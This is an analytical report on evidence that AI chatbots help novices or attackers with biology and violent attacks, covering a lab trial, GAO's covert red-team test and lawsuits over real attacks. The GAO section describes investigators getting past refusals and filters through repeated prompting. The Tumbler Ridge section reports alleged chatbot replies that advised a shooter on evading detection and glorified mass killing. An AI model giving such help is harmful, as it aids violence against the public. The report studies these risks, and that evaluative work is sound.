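The underlying measure is weaker than either description, because it counts the cases in which a participant's notes gave no indication of trouble with safeguards. The list of suggested topics for the notes included moments when a chatbot had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not mention refusals or safeguards. Someone who met three refusals, switched to another model and forgot to note it would count as having had no difficulty. The 89.6% is 69 of the 77 cases, and the notes in the other eight contained a complaint.

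The labels are also unreliable. The language model that sorted the notes marked a chatbot refusal in 24.7% of the cases with chatbots, but also in 22.1% of the internet-only cases, where nobody had a chatbot. The 24.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots refused.

Some of the models refused many questions when tested directly. Zhang and colleagues tested four models without human users on Long-Form Virology, and two refused most or all of the requests. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the pathogen and molecular biology tests. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it. Participants probably had little trouble getting answers in large part because they could use other models. If so, a strict safeguard on one chatbot does little while a comparable chatbot answers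 the same question.

The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and most laboratory users want a chatbot to explain why a routine procedure failed. The trial shows that novices could get help with dual-use biology of this kind, but it did not test how the same chatbots would respond to someone who openly asked for help with a weapon. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, and suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter people better than refusals.

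### Newer models and practical skill

The trial used models from the first half of 2025, and later models have more knowledge. SecureBio found that one unreleased model scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other model it had tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, ranks the model Beam among the best performers on the 107 virology questions that need no image, on which experts scored 21.1%. Older multiple-choice biology tests can no longer measure such gains because models approached perfect scores on most of them some time ago. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed three tests that companies relied on and found that only the Virology Capabilities Test still left much room for improvement. Novices using current models would probably score higher than those in the trial, even if they still failed to obtain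 some of the information the models could provide.

Higher scores do not necessarily make a novice more capable in practice. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise but are much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because a written question already clearly describes what went wrong and lists possible answers. In a laboratory, a novice first has to notice the problem, then describe it well enough for a chatbot to help, and then carry out the advice by hand. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It bases this partly on a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*,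 in which 5.2% of novices with chatbots completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

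## Novices in a laboratory with and without chatbots

That laboratory trial is the largest public test of whether chatbots help beginners with practical biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes five tasks modelled on the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Vaccine researchers use this procedure, but an attacker could misuse it. For safety, the team chose harmless materials and biologically unconnected tasks, so that combining the products of different tasks could not create something dangerous.

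### Eight weeks with a goal and no method

The team recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Many were therefore not new to biology, unlike the ten people who answered the written virology questions.

All participants first had four hours of general training in using chatbots. Then 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus any chatbot from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block some dangerous biology questions, so filters can't explain any lack of uplift.

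Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The warm-up task was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Finally, participants measured how much of a particular RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, was in a sample.

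Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try as often as they liked.

The comparison with the internet-only group was cleaner than in many uplift trials. The network blocked AI tools for that group, including the AI summaries in search engines, and nobody could email or message an expert for help. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the group reported occasionally using AI for help with the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, because the limited supplies it had provided made the original mark unrealistic, but it did so before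 learning who had been in which group.

### The main result

The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if chatbots made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

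Only one more person finished in the group without chatbots than in the chatbot group. If two more chatbot users had finished, their group would have been ahead, with a rate of 7.8%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that chatbots made people worse at completing the whole sequence.

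The result is also weak evidence that chatbots made no difference, because the trial had low statistical power. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed, because comparing four successes with five provides very little information.

When the planners chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish. With about 76 people in each group, that would have meant roughly 14 successes against 31, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The internet-only group's actual completion rate was about a third of what they had assumed. The team then used this lower rate to calculate how likely the trial had been to detect various effects.

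| Scenario | Completion with internet only | Completion with chatbots | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Chatbots triple the odds of finishing | 6.6% | about 17% | 73% |
| Chatbots double the odds of finishing | 6.6% | about 12% | 36% |

The planners' assumption also amounts to nearly a tripling of the odds, so power fell from 90% to 73% mostly because the tasks were harder than expected. If chatbots had truly doubled the odds, a trial like this would have failed to detect the effect almost two times in three.

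In a companion survey, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, also expected more, estimating completion rates of 12% without chatbots and 27% with them. They judged the difficulty of the work more accurately than the planners did, but both groups expected chatbots to more than double the completion rate. The planners' prediction was least accurate for DNA assembly. They expected chatbots to raise success on that task from 58.5% to 85.5%, their largest predicted gain, but it was the only task on which the chatbot group did worse.

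### Single tasks and partial progress

More people succeeded at single tasks, which makes those comparisons more informative.

| Task | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

The difference was clearest in cell culture, with 53 successes in the chatbot group and 42 in the other. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Chatbot users also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with chatbots succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025).

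Both P values make the evidence look a little stronger than it is. The team tested only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would give values roughly twice as high. It also did not adjust for testing several tasks, which raises the chance that one result will look significant by luck. Restricting the comparison to people with good attendance can upset the balance that random assignment creates, although here it left 64 people in each group. A real benefit in cell culture seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

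The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses data from every task to estimate the effect on each and accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that novices with chatbots are 1.4 times as likely to succeed as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so chatbots may provide no benefit, but the model gives about an 85% probability that they help.

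The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure registered in advance. It also depends on chatbots having broadly similar effects on different tasks. On the full core sequence, the raw completion rates give a ratio of 0.79, while the statistical model gives 1.32 because the gains in cell culture and virus production raise the estimate. Someone who thinks chatbots help with growing cells but not with assembling DNA has reason to distrust that adjustment.

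The researchers also looked at how far people got before they stopped. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, all except the final step of DNA assembly, the share of people who got that far was higher in the chatbot group. (In the plain-language account, the figure is 16 of 17.) The probability that chatbots helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

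The figure of 21 of 22 is less decisive than it sounds because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few more people starting a task can put the chatbot group ahead at several steps in a row. Some early steps also required little skill, such as starting the task or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. Starting still matters, because a person who would otherwise have given up on the first day might eventually finish if they had longer than eight weeks.

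### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The results are hard to reconcile with a large increase in the number of novices who can complete the whole sequence under these conditions. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6.9 points in favour of the chatbot group. This excludes both the 15-point gain the forecasters expected and the planners' figure of 21.6 points.

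The result is much less reassuring in relative terms. So few people finished without a chatbot that a gain of 6.6 percentage points, which is within the interval, would double the completion rate. Whether such a gain would matter depends on how many people try and how much damage each success could do, neither of which the trial studied.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that made the work easier in some respects and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and it simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly. Participants also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could spend more than 156 hours, get advice from other people and learn to use the chatbots better. The team warns against treating its figures as an estimate of the worst case.

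An average can also hide a large benefit to a few capable people, who would be the most worrying in practice. The team checked for this in cell culture, the only task with enough successes. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, by about the same amount in both groups. Previous experience with chatbots or biology didn't clearly change how much the chatbots helped. With groups this small, the check could have missed all but large differences.

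One of the trial's leaders discusses its wider use in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts had disagreed about how often unaided novices would succeed. The trial provides a baseline that would help policymakers interpret a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody can check this expert judgement directly, but it suggests that even a dramatic laboratory result would raise the risk by a smaller factor, perhaps because so many other obstacles remain.

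### Why written scores did not carry over

The models in this trial came from the same generation as those that helped novices score several times higher on written virology questions. Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for the difference between the written and laboratory results. Someone growing cells, for example, has to judge by eye whether they look healthy and handle them without contaminating them. A video can show this better than text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, and chatbot users kept watching videos throughout the trial.

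However, the results suggest that the need for tacit knowledge does not always keep novices out. Cell culture depends heavily on practical skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher. The team says this rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the belief that such skills require a mentor, although it had assumed a rate of 53% when planning the study. Cell culture was also the task on which chatbots seemed to help most. Videos and repeated attempts can apparently teach much of what an experienced colleague would, and a chatbot can add clear step-by-step instructions.

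Novices did worst where the work demanded exact details. In DNA assembly, they had to choose the right fragments and materials, but the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong items. Chatbot users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. The novices had little basis for doubting answers that sounded confident, though a trained biologist might have spotted the mistakes. In the small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, invented details about the equipment similarly confused volunteers.

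Novices may also have prompted the chatbots poorly, like the participants in the medical trial who left out important symptoms, but the evidence for this is mixed. The novices sent an average of 23 messages a day, though some hardly used the chatbots at all. About 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. That figure may be too high, because the count left out images sent to Claude. Novices who wrote more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Better questions might still have helped, since the amount of use is a poor measure of its quality.

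Between the second week and the eighth, experience also made chatbot users less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks themselves probably did not cause this difference. The internet-only group could only guess how much a chatbot would have helped, and seems to have overestimated it.

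### What newer models change

The trial's results apply to models that are now well over a year old. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The team notes that newer systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing procedures. Wrong sequences and materials were a main reason chatbots failed at DNA assembly, so the results of a repeat trial might differ most on that task.

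Repeating the trial would be slow but not especially expensive by the standards of AI testing. According to METR, it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the written tests. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, since adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place, and identifies skilled staff as the main shortage. According to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI was also investing in laboratory studies in which novices do harmless stand-in tasks.

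Companies can get answers faster from written exercises than from laboratory trials. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

The company released its newer model in November 2026 in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and Mythos is available only on application. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology results from the system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. Teams that included biology experts used Mythos 5.2 to write reports on two research scenarios, one about viruses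 that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and doing calculations, but overrated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The estimates of time saved are also based on the opinions of graders and participants, and no comparison group worked without the model. These estimates support the claim that the model speeds up desk research, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could carry out the plans.

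These exercises concentrate on experts partly because Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the previous version's assessment. Its tests therefore measure whether a model can replace or greatly speed up specialists. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach this higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would show that a model had reached it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

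OpenAI has taken a similar step. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gave a 2025 product that rating as a precaution, while acknowledging that the company had no definitive evidence that the product could give such help. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that a later model for biology research met the High threshold in the company's own evaluations but fell below the next level, "Critical". By August 2026, the company was applying the High rating to new models in the ordinary ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had previously tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

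Both companies' ratings are consistent with the Active Site trial. The ratings apply to newer models and include a margin for caution, while the trial measured what average beginners achieved by hand in eight weeks. Higher scores on written tests make it likely that a new trial would find chatbots more helpful, especially with errors in the details, but those tests don't measure how much of that help would carry over to laboratory work. SecureBio also tests whether models can write code to operate a laboratory robot. If robots could do more of the manual work, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter less, though the novice would need access to a robot.

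Companies cannot wait for each trial before deciding on safeguards. According to METR, companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a laboratory trial takes months. Filters also take months to develop, and early versions may block legitimate science questions. The article therefore recommends building and testing filters before a trial shows that they are needed, so that a company can reduce the number of harmless questions they block in advance and then switch them on quickly.

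## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested the public versions of chatbots with their safeguards on. The chatbots in the laboratory trial had run without their usual biology filters. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

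Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to review the malicious use of AI. She is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO normally reviews the work of government, so a secret test of commercial products was unusual. The companies did not know about the test at the time, according to *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (FedScoop, 2026).

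### One attempt per chatbot

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators identified the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026 from usage statistics, then randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO calls them Platforms A to D in the published results and doesn't reveal which is which.

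Some press accounts describe these results imprecisely. The opening of ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions only bomb plots, although two of the four plans concerned the grid. FedScoop says both grid plans used the same method, but GAO lists two different methods.

GAO tested each chatbot once. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, GAO had decided to end a test as soon as the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests ended in under 12 hours. All four chatbots suggested a method and a location, and three suggested a time.

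One success shows that a chatbot can give such help, but it is very little evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. Even if the four tests are treated as repeated attempts at the same task, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 40% to 100%. For a single chatbot, the lower limit is under 3%. The chatbots also can't be ranked, because none was tested on both scenarios.

Hassan said that a terrorist could walk away with "a concrete playbook" in 12 hours, but GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Although its professional investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, a real beginner might have taken longer or failed to recognise a useful answer. Someone with relevant expertise might have been faster.

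### How GAO checked the plans

GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could safely check. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and looked for suggested materials. They did not build a device or attack anything, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step because of safety concerns and lack of time.

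On this basis, GAO judged all four sets of information sufficient to plan and execute an attack. According to Brinsa, GAO used "viable" to mean that someone could probably carry out a plan based on that information. An attack based on sufficient information could still fail because of the weather, traffic or police. In stronger terms, GAO concluded that malicious actors who carried out the plans could have caused "grave harm" to the country's security and economy.

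Experts can identify a plan that could not work, but they find it harder to predict what an untrained person would manage to do with a plan. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with chatbots would finish the core tasks. The trial is a reason for caution about GAO's judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement was wrong, because an attack that requires less manual skill than virology would leave less room for that kind of error.

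The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro reports that one showed roads in the wrong place and that a visit to the site of another revealed an obstacle. Brinsa reports that a third proposed a date when nothing was scheduled at the location. Errors like these could ruin an attack if nobody noticed them, but anyone who visited the site or checked a calendar could find them. The wrong genetic sequences that chatbots gave novices in the laboratory were much harder for a beginner to spot.

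### Hours instead of weeks or months

The uplift that GAO describes is a saving of time. Its central finding is that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

Only the first half of that comparison comes from the test. GAO describes no control group that worked on the same scenarios with a search engine, so "weeks or months" was not measured. It may reflect the opinion of the experts GAO consulted, and they may be right, but the test doesn't show how much longer the investigators would have taken without a chatbot.

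Earlier trials did not directly measure how much time chatbots save on long research tasks. RAND gave all its teams the same seven weeks, so its exercise could compare the quality of their plans but not their speed. The British trial on political questions timed people, and those with chatbots finished about 10% sooner, but their research took only about 20 minutes. Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2 suggest a much larger saving on long research tasks, but that figure also depends on graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model.

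A large time saving is still plausible, because a chatbot with retrieval can quickly collect scattered material. GAO could have tested the claim by giving a second set of investigators the same scenarios, the same 24-hour limit and only a search engine. If most of them had run out of time, the result would have supported a large saving, though it would not have shown whether the work takes two days or two months without a chatbot. If they had also finished within 12 hours, the result would have refuted the central finding.

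The answer matters because time is an obstacle for someone planning harm. Weeks of tedious research give a person time to lose interest, make mistakes or attract attention. But a company cannot stop a chatbot from saving that person time without making it worse for everyone else.

### Hundreds of prompts and a few bad answers

The safeguards reacted in all four tests by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, depending on the platform. Brinsa reports that the investigators first tried ready-made prompts from published sources, which failed on every chatbot. GAO then bypassed the safeguards with techniques that it calls common but does not publish.

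Some measures took effect only after the investigators had obtained the information they wanted. One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day after testing, but GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. A late suspension does not remove information the user already has, but it could interrupt someone who still needs help with the next stage.

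Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who presented the findings, said one company had classified its chatbot's responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts. About a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third redirected the user towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that GAO had still obtained the information it wanted.

OpenAI made a similar count in its letter to GAO. It reviewed 325 responses from ChatGPT and found that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. That is a failure rate of 0.9%. (FedScoop does not name the company behind the other breakdown, so the two counts may or may not describe the same conversations.)

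A persistent user can succeed even when the failure rate is low, because they get so many chances. A simplified calculation assumes that each answer has the same small chance, p, of being unsafe, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in 300 is then 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| Chance that one answer is unsafe | Chance of at least one unsafe answer in 300 |
|---|---|
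| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

To keep the chance of at least one unsafe answer below 5% over 300 prompts, a company would need a failure rate of about one answer in 5,900. Real conversations don't fit the formula exactly. A user who learns from each refusal will probably do better than it predicts, while a single unsafe answer may contain only a small part of what an attacker needs. But the calculation shows why a test that asks each question once can overstate a safeguard's strength against someone who keeps trying.

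The companies and GAO also judged different things. The companies graded answers one at a time, whereas GAO assessed everything a chatbot had provided by the end. OpenAI's three substandard answers may have contained the crucial details, or much of the useful information may have come from answers that its policy allowed. Outsiders can't tell which, because GAO withheld the transcripts to prevent misuse. In the first case, OpenAI would need to catch a few more bad answers, but in the second it would need a system that recognises a harmful project as it develops over a conversation. Brinsa doubts that a system can do this if it judges each message against the story the user is telling.

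The four tests show that the safeguards detected enough danger to intervene but still did not stop the chatbots from giving the information. They can't establish Walsh's broader claim, made to an interviewer, that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology".

### How the companies replied

All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. These replies are reasonable, since companies replace their models every few months, but GAO has not published a repeat test that would show whether the changes worked.

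SpaceXAI also noted that the answers GAO tested came from paid American accounts, which it moderates under separate rules. The investigators had started with free accounts and later paid for higher usage limits on three of the four chatbots. The Grok result may therefore not apply to every user, though paying customers are not unusual.

Anthropic gave the most critical reply. It took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content out of an AI system, but it said it could not verify GAO's results. According to ABC News, GAO did share its findings with companies that asked for them. Anthropic also said it uses several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, another may catch what it missed. GAO's test is a fair challenge to that approach because its investigators had to get past the whole system, not just one filter.

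Anthropic also objected to the comparison between the models. GAO's results are indeed a poor basis for comparing them, because GAO used different scenarios and made only one attempt per chatbot. The objection doesn't affect the main result, which requires only one success on each chatbot. It also doesn't address the more doubtful comparison between hours and weeks.

GAO concluded that misuse of the technology is "a growing risk to national and economic security", but a test carried out once cannot show that the risk is growing. GAO could measure a trend by repeating the same scenarios on later models, ideally with several attempts on each. The companies' promises of improvement are a good reason to do so.

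### How other testers chose their cases

Two other exercises selected their cases differently. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the news network CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Testing ten chatbots rather than four gives a better idea of whether a weakness is common across the industry. If every chatbot receives the same requests, the results can also be used to compare companies, which GAO's design does not allow. But a failure rate from such a test applies only to the requests the testers chose. Campaigners and journalists looking for dangerous behaviour have good reason to choose requests likely to reveal it, and most users never ask anything similar.

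In April 2026, The New York Times worked from transcripts that scientists gave it. People generally send a newspaper conversations that alarmed them, and have little reason to send ones in which the chatbot refused or gave a useless answer. The transcripts can prove that a particular exchange took place, and they let other specialists examine exactly what the chatbot wrote, which GAO's redactions prevent for its own test. But nobody can tell from them how common such exchanges are, because the scientists may have had or seen any number of other conversations without finding anything worth reporting.

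## Attackers who consulted chatbots, and the lawsuits that followed

Tests with pretend attackers can show what a chatbot will answer, but the participants intend no harm. Since January 2025, investigators have also recovered chatbot conversations from people who went on to carry out real attacks. These records are patchy because police usually describe the attacker's questions and say much less about the replies, and the most serious claims come from lawsuits still in progress.

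### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a US Army Special Forces soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, fatally shot himself at the scene. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he had used ChatGPT to research explosives, where to buy materials and how to stay anonymous. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

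OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. Google responded similarly after campaigners tested its chatbot with simulated attackers. According to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, Google said the answers contained nothing "actionable" beyond what a library or the open web offers. A search engine would probably have been about as useful for most of the questions the Las Vegas police described. One question may have required an answer specific to Livelsberger's plan, and a chatbot could have saved him some work on that one.

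The published evidence shows that Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT, which is less than McMahill's description implies. The police account doesn't establish that he needed the chatbot's help. As a Special Forces soldier, he probably knew more about explosives than most people, and a week after the blast investigators were still unsure what had set it off.

### Palm Springs, May 2025

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured other people and destroyed the clinic's building. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* summarises an affidavit filed with the criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park. It refers to records from an unnamed AI chat application indicating that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions about four months before the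 attack.

The summary covers his questions but not the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot may have explained the chemistry correctly, got it wrong or refused to answer. Bombers found such information in books and on websites for decades before chatbots existed. A chatbot could have explained it more clearly or answered follow-up questions, but there is no public evidence that this one did.

There is much more evidence of human help. Prosecutors alleged that Park shipped Bartkus large quantities of raw materials, paid for more a few days before the bombing, and stayed at Bartkus's house for two weeks while the pair ran experiments in the garage. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) reported in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* that the two men had met in fringe online forums through a shared opposition to human procreation. If the allegations are true, Park supplied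 materials and worked on the experiments with Bartkus, which neither a search engine nor a chatbot could do. Bartkus consulted the chatbot three days before Park arrived, so he may have been preparing for the experiments. Park died in federal custody in June 2025, before the allegations could be tested at trial.

### Pirkkala, May 2025

Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived with injuries that the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset described as superficial. A district court convicted the boy of three attempted murders and concluded that he had wanted to kill the girls and become famous for it. A psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible, so he went into involuntary psychiatric treatment instead of being sentenced, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three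 counts of attempted murder*.

Two kinds of evidence connect him to AI. Shortly before the attack, he emailed a newspaper a manifesto in which, according to reports that day, he claimed to have used ChatGPT in his planning. Court reporters later wrote that police had found hundreds of AI queries about subjects such as anatomy and school attacks, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI search technology*. The police finding is stronger evidence, since someone who wants to be famous has reason to embellish a manifesto, but it doesn't confirm that ChatGPT answered all those queries.

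A search engine could have answered many questions on these subjects. Conversation with a chatbot may have helped more with the writing. Citing an analysis by GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a boy who spent months refining his manifesto and plan with a chatbot. But a better manifesto mainly serves publicity, and a stabbing requires far less technical knowledge than a bomb, so there was little expertise for a chatbot to add.

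### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

The fourth case is the most serious, and the only one in which the company is known to have noticed the attacker beforehand. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded 27 people and killed herself.

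Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. The company later said her activity had not shown "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referring a case to law enforcement. She opened a second account to get around the ban.

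The family of a badly injured girl sued in March. The suits that followed in US courts in April appear to be the first in the country to allege that ChatGPT helped facilitate a mass shooting (Insurance Journal, 2026). The cases later grew to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia joined them in September. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

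Many of the details became public only in December 2026, when the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes from the chat logs. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) sets out the main allegations:

- ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, and wrote an imaginary news story and encyclopaedia entry about them.
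- It gave her advice about firearms and helped her fix a problem with a weapon part that she is believed to have used in the attack.
- After she mentioned that OpenAI had shut down her first account for violent content, it advised her on how to avoid detection in future.
- It wrote that reaching a certain death toll would make her "infamous" and "worshipped".
- On the day of the attack, it answered a question about the timing of school shootings.

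The plaintiffs also allege that a specialist investigations team urged OpenAI to report the first account to the Canadian police, and that OpenAI's leaders refused because handing over the logs would have exposed the company to enormous liability. Internal messages could fairly easily prove that the team made the recommendation, but proving the motive for the refusal requires evidence of what the leaders were thinking.

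OpenAI asked the court to keep the logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, but she allowed the parties to black out references to third parties and specific guidance on making weapons.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI called the massacre an "unspeakable tragedy", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. In court, the company has contested its legal responsibility and the plaintiffs' account of the conversations. It first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In a motion to dismiss that became public in December, it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves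 to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

Those numbers support OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were working much of the time. But nobody can calculate a refusal rate without the total number of prompts, and GAO's test showed that a persistent user can get harmful answers even when failures are rare. The numbers can also help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals to one user can signal to a company that something may be wrong, depending on what the refused prompts were about and whether anyone was tracking the refusals.

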